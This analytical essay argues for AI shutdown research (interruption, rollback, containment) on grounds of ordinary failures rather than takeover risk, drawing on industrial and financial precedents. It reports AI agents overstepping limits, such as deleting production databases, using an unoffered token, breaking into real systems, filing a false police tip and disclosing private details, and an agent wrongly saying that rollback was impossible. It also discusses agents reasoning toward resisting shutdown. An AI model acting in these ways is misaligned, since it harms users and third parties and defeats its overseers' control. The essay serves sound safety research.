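# The case for AI shutdown research that does not depend on catastrophe

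## The argument and the terms it uses

AI shutdown research is the study of how to halt an AI system that is going wrong, undo what it has done and limit beforehand what it can do. Its best-known motivation is the fear that a very capable AI might resist its operators and take power from them. Another motivation, familiar to engineers in most industries, is that machines break, and a broken machine usually does more damage if it is left running. The two motivations lead to some of the same research, but a person can accept either without the other.

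The second case relies mostly on an invented example. An online shop uses an AI system to handle refunds. One evening an employee rewords the refund policy, and from ten o'clock the system refunds the whole order when a customer has returned only a single item. It sends 40 wrong refunds an hour, each about £30 too large, and nobody is on shift. By eight in the morning it has sent 400, and the shop has lost about £12,000. The owner wants to stop the system, then get the money back, and wishes somebody had put a limit on the system the day before.

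The system in the example is an AI agent, which is an AI model with tools such as files, accounts and web access that let it act as well as answer. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, in Homeland Security News Wire, describes the software between the model and its tools as a "harness", which determines which actions the agent can take. A tool call is a single request from an agent to a tool, such as a request to send an email, delete a file or, in the example, issue one of the wrong refunds.

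Interruption means halting a running AI system, or one part of its activity, before it finishes. For example, the owner of a customer service agent could switch it off entirely, or stop it from issuing refunds but let it keep answering questions about delivery times.

Rollback means returning a model, its settings or the data it changed to an earlier good state. It would restore the old policy wording and the shop's order records, but not the £12,000, which is now in other people's bank accounts. Similarly, according to an opinion column in Gulf News, halting an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, so staff must check whether each payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped.

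Containment means setting limits in advance on what a failing system can reach or change. If the shop had held every refund after the fortieth for a person to check, it could have lost at most £1,200 that night.

### The ordinary argument

The ordinary framing justifies shutdown research by failures like this one. Its steps are:

1. AI systems in use fail, even after testing.
2. Some of those failures do harm that grows for as long as the system runs.
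3. Interruption, rollback and containment reduce that harm.
4. The reduction is worth more than the controls cost.
5. Current methods fall short, and research can close part of the gap.

It follows that research on stopping, undoing and limiting AI systems is worth funding. Evidence could overturn any of the five premises, but the fourth also needs a judgement about how to price a harm such as a leaked medical record.

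The first premise is the easiest to support, and incident counts are evidence for it. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives, whose organisations had an average of 54 AI agent incidents in the previous year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. ITPro, in *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, reported a survey for the communications company Sinch in which 74% of respondents had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. The share was 81% among firms that described their safeguards as fully mature, which Sinch attributes to better monitoring finding more failures. Both companies sell to the people they surveyed, so the exact figures deserve some suspicion. A "rollback" in Sinch's sense may also be a decision to withdraw a product, which is a slower process than halting a running system in an emergency. Still, the premise is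 only that failures are common, and that would remain true even if either survey had large errors.

The claim that harm grows with time is narrower, and testing it requires knowing how each incident unfolded. IBM's respondents classed 17% of their incidents as high severity, taking more than four hours to contain, or about nine a year for the average organisation. A third of these caused cascading system failures, which delay plausibly makes worse. Another 37% led to data exposure or security breaches, where the worst of the harm may occur in the first minute.

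An experiment by Vals AI, which TechRadar described in *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, shows both patterns. Six AI assistants tried to recover a train fare after the deadline for claims had passed. Grok 4.7 sent 116 messages in the first simulated week and had sent 187 by day fifteen, 50 of them to one MP's office. An owner who stopped it after the first week would have prevented the other 71. Fable 5.1 passed details of the passenger's sick mother to five organisations, and stopping it afterwards could not have undone the disclosure. Vals AI ran each model only once and told it to try everything, whatever it took, so the experiment illustrates how harm can accumulate but is poor evidence of how often it does.

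Some failures happen too fast for a person to interrupt. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider. The agent had found an access token elsewhere in the system, and The Indian Express reported in *'No warning, no confirmation'* that nothing restricted what the token could do. PocketOS restored a partial backup, with large gaps. Containment could have prevented the loss and a better backup could have repaired it, so the case supports two of the three kinds of control but does not support a faster off switch.

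The premise that the controls reduce harm is nearly self-evident for the refund agent, but stopping can also cause damage. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that suddenly ceasing to act may be far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask in *Corrigibility* whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should freeze its heavy machinery at once, with people standing nearby. Some actions are also hard to undo. A British shop owner wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked the shop's chat assistant into an 80% discount, placed an order of more than £8,000 and then refused to let the owner cancel it, as Hindustan Times reported in *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*. JPMorgan Chase has cautioned customers that authorised transactions might not be reversible,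 according to Black Enterprise in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). The best evidence on this premise would come from trials of each kind of control and from industries that have used stop controls for decades. IBM found 25% fewer incidents at organisations that build control into their AI systems, but those organisations may be better run in other ways, and the figure doesn't measure the harm each incident does, which is what the premise is about.

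A sceptic has most reason to question the comparison with cost. Suppose the refund fault would occur once every two years, and a control would catch it within the first hour. The control would save £10,800 each time, so it would be worth up to £5,400 a year to the shop, minus its price and the cost of false stops, which interrupt a system that was working properly. These costs can be large. Sinch found that 84% of AI engineering teams spend at least half their time on safety infrastructure. A small shop with a reliable agent could easily lose money on the control, but the premise only requires controls to save more than they cost across enough systems. Data on losses per hour, failure rates and false-stop rates would settle whether they do.

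The last premise makes this a case for research rather than for buying controls. If adequate methods already exist and companies have not installed them, the remedy is for companies to buy them or for regulators to require them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives some support to the view that adequate methods exist. It says that standard practices such as staged deployment and layered defences should reduce accident risk significantly when companies implement them properly. However, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that software safety engineering relies on a control structure that humans programmed explicitly, which an AI model lacks.

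Amodei and colleagues take a middle position. They grant that ad hoc fixes have handled many problems. For example, a robot helicopter can be hard-coded to climb when it gets too close to the ground. Such fixes work when designers can list what might go wrong, which they probably cannot do for an agent running a power grid. The premise therefore looks stronger for agents with broad duties than for a refund bot. Measured gaps in detecting, stopping and undoing failures would confirm it.

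### The takeover argument

The takeover framing supports shutdown research by a different route:

1. Developers are building agents that pursue goals, and some of these agents may become able to interfere with attempts to stop them.
2. Almost any goal gives such an agent a reason to avoid being stopped.
3. Developers may fail to train that reason away.
4. An agent that is capable enough might succeed in resisting.
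5. The loss of human control could then be permanent, and could include mass death or extinction.

Here the conclusion is that people should learn to build agents that accept shutdown before they build agents able to refuse it.

*Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) supports the second premise by arguing that even the goal of bringing someone coffee implies avoiding shutdown, because an agent that has halted can't bring coffee. The agent doesn't need to hate people or have a survival instinct. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) distinguishes agents that can resist shutdown from those that can't. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, cannot prevent its operators from turning it off, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. If an agent can disable its off switch, copy itself to new servers or make threats, the outcome also depends on its goals. Thornley notes that "wants",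 said of a machine, can be shorthand for "acts as if it wants". On the third premise, Thornley points out that today's most capable systems come from an automated process of trial and error, and that even the engineers who oversee it have little idea what goes on inside the resulting systems.

The argument from catastrophe depends heavily on the loss of control being permanent. After its nine-second incident, PocketOS could hire lawyers, restore what it had and write stricter permissions. Engineers generally improve their systems by surviving failures and studying them, and nobody could do that after a permanent loss of control. If the stakes are that high, a fairly small probability is enough to justify a lot of research, but critics dispute the probability. Thornley's theorems, for instance, apply to agents whose preferences meet certain conditions, and whether the agents companies train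 will meet them is an open question.

A catastrophe premise is one that assigns a meaningful probability to mass death, extinction or permanent loss of control through AI. The takeover argument depends on such a premise. The ordinary argument is compatible with one but does not depend on it, because the shop has lost £12,000 whether the probability of takeover is zero or a half. Somebody who thinks takeover is likely can therefore use the ordinary argument sincerely.

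The independence is not complete, though. Interruption reduces harm only if the agent does not defeat it, so the ordinary argument rests on an unstated assumption that most failing systems will not resist. This has to be true of enough of the systems in use to make the controls worthwhile, but not of every system that anyone will ever build.

### Two lines of descent

Soares and colleagues gave the takeover line its technical form in a paper they presented at a workshop in January 2015. Most of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI. They called an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or turn it off. They also posed the shutdown problem, which is how to give an agent goals that make it halt when someone presses a button but don't lead it to prevent or cause the press. They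 found no formula that met all their requirements, and they stressed that the button was a toy model they did not expect to install in a real agent.

Their paper also concedes that with the AI of their day, "one can simply stop the system and modify it arbitrarily". On their account, stopping an ordinary system was a solved problem and the difficulty lay in the future. Advocates of the ordinary argument can agree with them about the future, but they dispute the word "simply", because a system may now have live payments in transit and tool calls spread over a dozen services.

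*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early statement of the accident view, followed in June 2016 from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems, and argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". Their running example was an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for moving a box, or that switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess. They expected such problems to grow as systems moved from making recommendations to direct control, because people cannot always oversee the systems or correct the harm in time.

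Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei was gentler in a podcast that August, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. Amodei found Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on smarter-than-human AI thought-provoking, but wanted for the time being to stick to the kinds of system people had already built, partly because that would better prepare researchers if the more distant scenarios arrived. The paper describes small accidents as "a very concrete threat" and the risk of larger ones as harder to gauge.

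Amodei and colleagues mention shutdown once, in passing, as an interesting problem in its own right. Their five research problems mostly concern how to prevent bad behaviour, so it would be a stretch to call the paper a case for shutdown research. The ordinary argument applies their way of thinking about accidents to what happens after prevention has failed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) also criticizes the original paper's taxonomy. It matches three of the problems to real deployments and looks for aspects of each that the framework does not adequately address. That taxonomy sorts accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong. This can leave out a lot, as in the refund case, where an employee changed a policy, nobody was on shift and there was no cap.

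It is also not always clear what counts as an accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* separates accidents from misuse, where people intend the harm, and from misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had offered it, and whether it did so knowingly is debatable, but the company needed a restricted token and a complete backup in either case.

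### True, sufficient, persuasive

People who favour the ordinary argument tend to make three claims for it at once, and each needs its own evidence.

One is that the argument is true: its premises hold and its conclusion follows. Failure rates, losses and trials of the controls decide this.

Another claim is that the argument is sufficient, meaning it would justify all the shutdown research worth doing. The argument could be true without being sufficient, because a company can have excellent commercial reasons to cap refunds and rehearse its backups but none to study an agent that conceals its intentions, which is the case Soares and colleagues cared about most.

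The remaining claim is that the ordinary argument is more persuasive. Homeland Security News Wire tells defence buyers that they need not resolve the debate over long-term risk before asking whether today's agents can be stopped under pressure, and the Gulf News column asks for stronger testing without requiring a belief that catastrophe is inevitable. Both show that writers now use the ordinary argument, but it would take experiments on readers to show whether it persuades people who are unmoved by the takeover argument. Even if it does, that would not show whether the controls are worth their cost.

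## How other industries came to require stop controls

Factory engineers, financial regulators and software companies had to decide whether stop controls were worth their cost long before anyone deployed an AI agent. Their decisions are good evidence that ordinary failures can justify requiring stop controls, but weaker evidence of how much harm the controls prevent, because an industry can adopt a control without measuring its effect.

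### Factory machines

The emergency stop on a factory machine is usually a red button on a yellow background. The 2006 edition of ISO 13850, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, and it covers hazards from malfunctions, human error and even normal operation (ISO, 2006). According to Eaton, which makes electrical equipment, the EU's Machinery Directive obliges builders to fit emergency stops to their machines. Builders therefore pay for the stops and presumably recover the money from buyers. Injured workers, damaged machinery and spoiled work justify the expense without anyone having to assume a catastrophe.

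Pressing the button settles that the machine will stop, but not how. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 and its American counterpart, NFPA 79, sort stops into three categories, which Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* sets out:

- Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts at once, and the machine comes to rest without further control.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to rest, then cuts it.
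- Category 2 brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

Cutting a machine's power immediately can be dangerous. A motor without power can't brake, so a heavy drum may keep spinning long after its motor loses current, when the motor could have slowed it in seconds. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet drops its load when the power is cut. ISO 13850 therefore allows either category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop and leaves the choice to a risk assessment, as iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* explains. The machine must then stay halted until someone resets it by hand at the place where the stop began, and the reset may permit a restart but must not trigger it.

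Engineers don't rely on an emergency stop alone to make a machine safe. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* calls it a "complementary" measure because it does not keep people away from the hazard. The later edition of the standard, from ISO (2015), exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Arguably, one would not have reduced the risk in the PocketOS deletion either. This suggests that AI agents, like factory machines, need containment first and an off switch second.

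### Trading firms

In November 2010 the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted Rule 15c3-5. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks, and one estimate put this "naked" access at 38% of daily US share trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) calculates that a faulty program with such access, sending 1,000 orders a second for 300 shares each at $20, could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed the fault for two minutes. The rule makes brokers check orders before they reach the market and block any that look erroneous or would breach a preset financial limit. This is more containment than interruption, because the limit applies whether or not anyone has noticed a fault.

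The SEC could point to real cases. On 30 September 2008, erroneous orders from a single firm pushed Google's shares down 93% at one point, and on 6 May 2010 the whole market dropped more than 5% within minutes. The SEC called events like the Google one potentially catastrophic, and it worried about the stability of the financial system as well as brokers' losses. But exchanges cancelled many of the Google trades and prices recovered soon after the May fall, so neither event came close to the kind of catastrophe that other arguments for AI shutdown research assume.

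The SEC estimated that 1,375 brokers would together spend $114.4 million to set up the controls and $112.9 million a year to run them, or a little over $80,000 per firm in each case. It accepted that small brokers might suffer most and that trading might become more expensive for customers. Several firms thought the estimates were far too low, and one expected compliance to cost ten to twenty times as much. The SEC judged that the benefits justified the costs, but it described the benefits in words and did not estimate their total value.

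Brokers had to comply from July 2011, with some requirements deferred to November, so the rule was fully in force when Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a software upgrade in which a technician missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the missed server started running Power Peg again and filled the same customer orders repeatedly.

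In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into some 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that named the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not linked that limit to its flow of orders, and it had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

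The technology team looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. In one attempted fix, it rolled back the new code on the seven servers where that code was working. The fault was in the old code underneath, so those seven servers began to malfunction too.

Knight is much stronger evidence for an off switch than PocketOS is. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting the servers after five minutes would have saved the firm about $400 million. Knight is weaker evidence for regulation than for an off switch, because its staff had reviewed its controls when the rule came in and concluded that they complied. In October 2013 the firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. On the SEC's estimates, Knight's loss would have covered the whole industry's set-up costs and three years of running costs. That comparison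 shows how much working controls could save, but the rule did not prevent the loss.

EU law goes further on interruption. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to set limits on each algorithm before they deploy it, and to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, because otherwise it could only stop everything at once. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, adds that one decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders or any subset of them, though firms don't need a single literal button. It also mentions gradual procedures, because a sudden withdrawal can itself disturb the market. The firms pay for these controls, which are meant to prevent disorderly trading. A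 kill function can't undo completed trades, so at Knight it would have limited the loss without reversing any of it.

### Software releases

Software companies adopted similar practices without a regulator requiring them. The best-known account is *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), in which Google engineers describe how they keep the company's services running. They attribute roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, and Knight's failure also began with such a change.

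Their main defence is a staged release. Engineers install the new version on a small share of servers, compare its error rate with the old version's, and continue only if the new one does no worse. If a fault makes the new version fail on 20% of the requests it handles, and it is running on 5% of servers, only 1% of all requests fail. The engineers can then withdraw it before it reaches the other servers. A staged release helps only if each stage runs the new code and someone checks the results. Knight had installed its code in stages over several days, but the customer orders that would trigger the fault did not start arriving until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not reveal it.

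Google's engineers also put new functions behind feature switches, settings that turn a function off without replacing the whole program. For larger faults, they return to the previous version. The book advises engineers to limit the damage first and look for the root cause afterwards, the reverse of what happened at Knight. Returning to the previous version, however, assumes that it is safe to run.

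After an incident, Google's engineers write a review in which they assume everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, and look for causes in tools and procedures. Reviewers who blamed Knight's technician would have missed that no procedure required a second person to check the work. A review can also be too narrow. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system but, according to the SEC, never asked whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

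These practices take engineers' time and slow releases, but they make outages fewer and shorter. Google also sets an "error budget", under which a service with a target of 99.9% availability may fail 0.1% of the time. A team that has used up the allowance holds back new releases until the service is reliable enough again. The case for this practice doesn't depend on catastrophe, because the budget accepts some failure and only limits the amount.

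### Driverless cars

A driverless car can't safely cut its power in the middle of a motorway, so engineers design it to reach a "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. A car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road may pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged sensor may do better to stop where it is. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres for reaching this condition, much as the machinery standards classify stops. The two simplest are stopping in a straight line and stopping within the lane.

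The minimal risk condition is one example of a safe state, in which operators can leave a system halted without causing further harm. Whether a state is safe depends on the surroundings. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions robotaxis that shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. A car that has stopped safely for its passenger may still block a fire engine. Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, local officials can declare an emergency zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the rules also let the department limit a fleet's size, where it drives, its speed and the weather it operates in,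 without banning it entirely.

The DMV restricted Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, in this way that November. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, after its cars drove into closed construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and by late July its cars were returning to freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 5 November three of them entered another construction closure, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), but city rides continued. The ban has no fixed end date, and the DMV won't lift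 it until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The regulator acted anyway, because the repeated failure could have killed a road worker. Waymo is losing business during the pause, mostly airport trips, according to the safety researcher Philip Koopman in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. If that holds on freeways, some passengers who switch to ordinary taxis will be less safe. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about safety in construction zones.

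### Where the analogy weakens

All of these controls depend on knowing what a harmful action looks like. A machine builder knows which parts move, and a broker's orders can be given numerical limits because each has a price and a quantity. Numerical limits also work for an AI agent that issues refunds, but they work badly for one with an email account, because the number of emails it sends doesn't show whether they are harmful. The agent that disclosed a sick mother's details while chasing a train fare did so in only a few messages.

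Failures are also harder to specify for AI agents. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its servers with the orders going in, and a mismatch would have exposed the fault. No equally simple check exists for an agent told to resolve a customer's complaint, and some critics doubt that engineers can write a usable specification for such systems at all. Driverless cars are the closest precedent, since nobody can list every situation a car will meet. The DMV managed without such a list by closing off a type of road. Similarly, a company could bar an agent from payments or medical records without predicting how the agent would fail, though it would lose any useful work the agent did there.

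The remaining difference is where the actions take effect. Knight's orders all left through its own servers, and a factory controls the power supply to its machines. An agent may book a hotel, change a supplier's records and post on a public website within a minute. Its owner can halt the agent, but the booking, the records and the post are on other companies' computers. To match the EU's kill function, the owner would need a record of which agent made each change, and each of those companies would have to agree to reverse the changes on its computers.

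## Measuring ordinary AI failures and the value of a faster stop

Someone deciding whether to pay for a stop control needs to know how much of the damage from an AI failure happened after a person or a program could have stepped in. Most accounts of failures focus on the total damage instead. Nearly all of the damage from the shop's refund agent happened after that point, but in some well-known failures none of it did, so those failures are not a reason to buy an off switch.

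### Reading an incident

Five facts are enough for a rough estimate of what stopping could have changed:

- The onset is the moment the system starts to misbehave.
- The first available signal is the earliest sign that would have revealed the failure to someone who looked, like the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored.
- Detection is the moment a person or a monitor notices. (A monitor is a program that watches the system and raises alerts.)
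- The stop is the moment the system can do nothing more.
- The last fact is how much of the damage people could undo.

Time to detect runs from the onset of the failure to its detection, time to decide runs from detection to the order to stop, and time to stop runs from the order until the system has halted. If a signal was available long before anyone noticed it, better monitoring could have shortened the time to detect.

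OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually complete timeline of one failure. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

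Time to detect was therefore about three days. The decision took less than a day, and the full stop took about another day. Even before the onset, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because its formal tests looked good and a small trial group of users liked the new version. But people who enjoy flattery tend to approve of a model that flatters them, so the trial group's approval was poor evidence that nothing was wrong. The refund shop would have a similar problem, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

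The table applies the same reading to this case and five others.

| Case | Onset | First available signal | Detection | Stop | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Testers' unease before launch | By 27 April | Partial on 27 April, full around 29 April | The model version, but not the advice it had given |
| Replit database deletion | By 18 July 2025 | Unknown | By 18 July | Too late to matter | The deletion |
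| Break-ins during Anthropic's security tests | January 2026 | Transcripts of the tests | 23 July (the January case in August) | 23 July | Not the access itself |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 service errors | By 14:06 UTC on 23 February 2026 | Unknown | By 14:06 | Repair at 14:57 | Failed requests, if users sent them again |
| PocketOS database deletion | 24 April 2026 | The deletion request | Within 10 minutes | Too late to matter | The deletion, after a long outage |
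| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Transcript of the test | 28 September | After detection | The tip, which police could discard |

### What a faster stop would have changed

A faster stop would have helped with the GPT-4o update because the harm grew with every conversation. If OpenAI had noticed the problem on Friday evening and taken as long to respond as it actually did, users would have had the faulty version for about two fewer days.

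The break-ins at outside organisations were similar but took much longer to discover. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was testing how well Claude could attack computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The incidents it found in that review went back to April, and in August it found another from January.

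Detection took about six months from the first break-in, while deciding and stopping together took less than a day, so a quicker off switch would have made almost no difference. Because all four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, catching the January one promptly might well have prevented the other three.

The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, took nine seconds and left no time to stop it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says he alerted the chief executive of Railway, the company's hosting provider, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane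 spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway's Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware also covered the recovery. Most of the harm therefore came from the outage, which grew worse by the hour after the agent had finished. Faster recovery, unlike halting the agent, could have shortened the outage.

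At the time, Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours before making them final, but the agent used a different route, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to that route too. With that delay, Crane's ten minutes would have been plenty of time to cancel the deletion.

The software company ServiceNow has also used the case to promote a product with a "kill switch" that can pause or stop any agent in a company. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, told the story to 25,000 people at a conference in Las Vegas. The article calls the victim "Rabbit OS", although the details match PocketOS, and leaves out the recovery. Someone would have had to press the kill switch within nine seconds to stop the deletion, so the product's limits on what agents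 may access are more relevant here.

The Replit case is harder to assess. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin didn't say in his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, how long the deletion took or how soon he noticed it, so outsiders can't calculate what a faster stop would have saved.

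The recovery is better documented. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but according to Vanlightly he tried one anyway and got his data back. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have invented its answer or not known what recovery options it had. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, states that a rollback includes database changes. If Lemkin had trusted the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Anyone filling in the last column of the table should therefore test what is recoverable rather than ask the system that caused the damage.

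Any harm from the false police tip came from a single step. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a form. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the message claimed that the sender had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page did not describe a suspect.

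Anthropic found the false tip 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable", while Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Both judgements are reasonable. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached an investigator, so the delay probably didn't harm the case, but that was mostly luck. If a detective had read the tip, the police might have spent weeks on a false lead, and Anthropic could have stopped them only by telling them it was false. Anthropic did stop the test after it found the tip, but that could only prevent further submissions.

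The remaining case is an ordinary service failure. On 23 February 2026, requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 began failing more often than usual. According to the status log, *Elevated errors on Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026), Anthropic began investigating at 14:06 UTC, found the cause at 14:54, made a repair at 14:57 and declared the incident over at 15:59. The harm was that people could not use the model. That harm presumably grew with time, but switching the model off would have made it worse. Users needed a repair, or another model to use until the repair was ready.

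A faster stop would clearly have reduced the harm in two of the six cases, and in both, most of the delay came before anyone had noticed a problem. Six cases are far too few to estimate how common either pattern is. They suggest, though, that "time to respond" is too coarse a measure, because it combines the time taken to notice a problem with the time taken to stop the system, and spending on a better off switch shortens only the second.

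### The loss formula

Suppose a failing system does harm at a steady rate from the onset until it halts. The total harm is the rate multiplied by the time, and the time is the sum of the three delays. Some failures also do harm that is complete before anyone could intervene, like the PocketOS deletion. Adding that gives:

**loss = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) + harm done at once**

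No stop control can reduce the last term, so it cancels out when a company compares its losses with and without a control. A failure can therefore be terrible and still add nothing to the case for a faster stop.

An invented example shows how the formula works. A large retailer's agent sends 600 refunds an hour that are each $40 too large, which costs $24,000 an hour, or $400 a minute. Without special controls, the retailer takes three and a half hours to notice, half an hour to decide and ten minutes to halt the agent, so it loses $100,000 over 4 hours 10 minutes. With a monitor, a clear rule about who may order a stop and a tested off switch, the three delays shrink to 15 minutes, 5 minutes and 1 minute, and the retailer loses $8,400 over 21 minutes.

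The controls therefore save $91,600 per incident. Faster detection accounts for $78,000 of that, a faster decision for $10,000 and the faster off switch for $3,600. If the retailer could afford just one improvement, it should buy the monitor, although the monitor saves money only if someone can act on its alerts.

If there were two such incidents a year, the controls would save $183,200. But they will also cause false stops. If there are twelve a year, and each costs $3,000 in delayed refunds and staff time, the retailer loses $36,000. That leaves $147,200, the most it should spend on the controls each year.

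Real failures rarely do harm at a steady rate, so the retailer may need to split an incident into periods and add up the loss in each. Suppose an employee notices something odd after two hours and, without knowing the cause, limits the agent to 60 refunds an hour. The agent runs for another 2 hours 10 minutes before anyone halts it. The first period costs $48,000 and the second $5,200, so the total loss is $53,200 instead of $100,000. OpenAI's late-night change to the system prompt was a similar partial stop that reduced the harm while the company prepared the full rollback.

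The retailer also needs to use its average incident, not its typical one. If nine out of ten incidents last ten minutes and the tenth runs for 50 hours over a holiday weekend, a typical incident costs $4,000, but the average is $123,600, almost all of it from that weekend. A manager who remembers only the typical incidents will think the controls are a waste of money, while one who has just dealt with the 50-hour incident will probably overestimate how often it will happen again.

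Some harms have no obvious price. Nobody knows what it costs when a chatbot encourages a user's impulsive decision, and OpenAI did not attempt an estimate. The formula can still be useful with another unit, such as the number of conversations people had with the faulty version. That count would show which delay did the most harm, but somebody would still have to decide what each conversation is worth before deciding how much money to spend on shortening the delay.

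### Changing the inputs until the case fails

The $147,200 depends on every number in the example. Each row of the table changes one input, keeps the others fixed, and shows the break-even value, where the controls save exactly as much as the false stops cost. At that value, the controls would not be worth having even if they were free.

| Input | In the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
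| Incidents | Two a year | About one every two and a half years |
| Wrong refunds per hour | 600 | 118 |
| Length of an incident without the controls | 4 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes |
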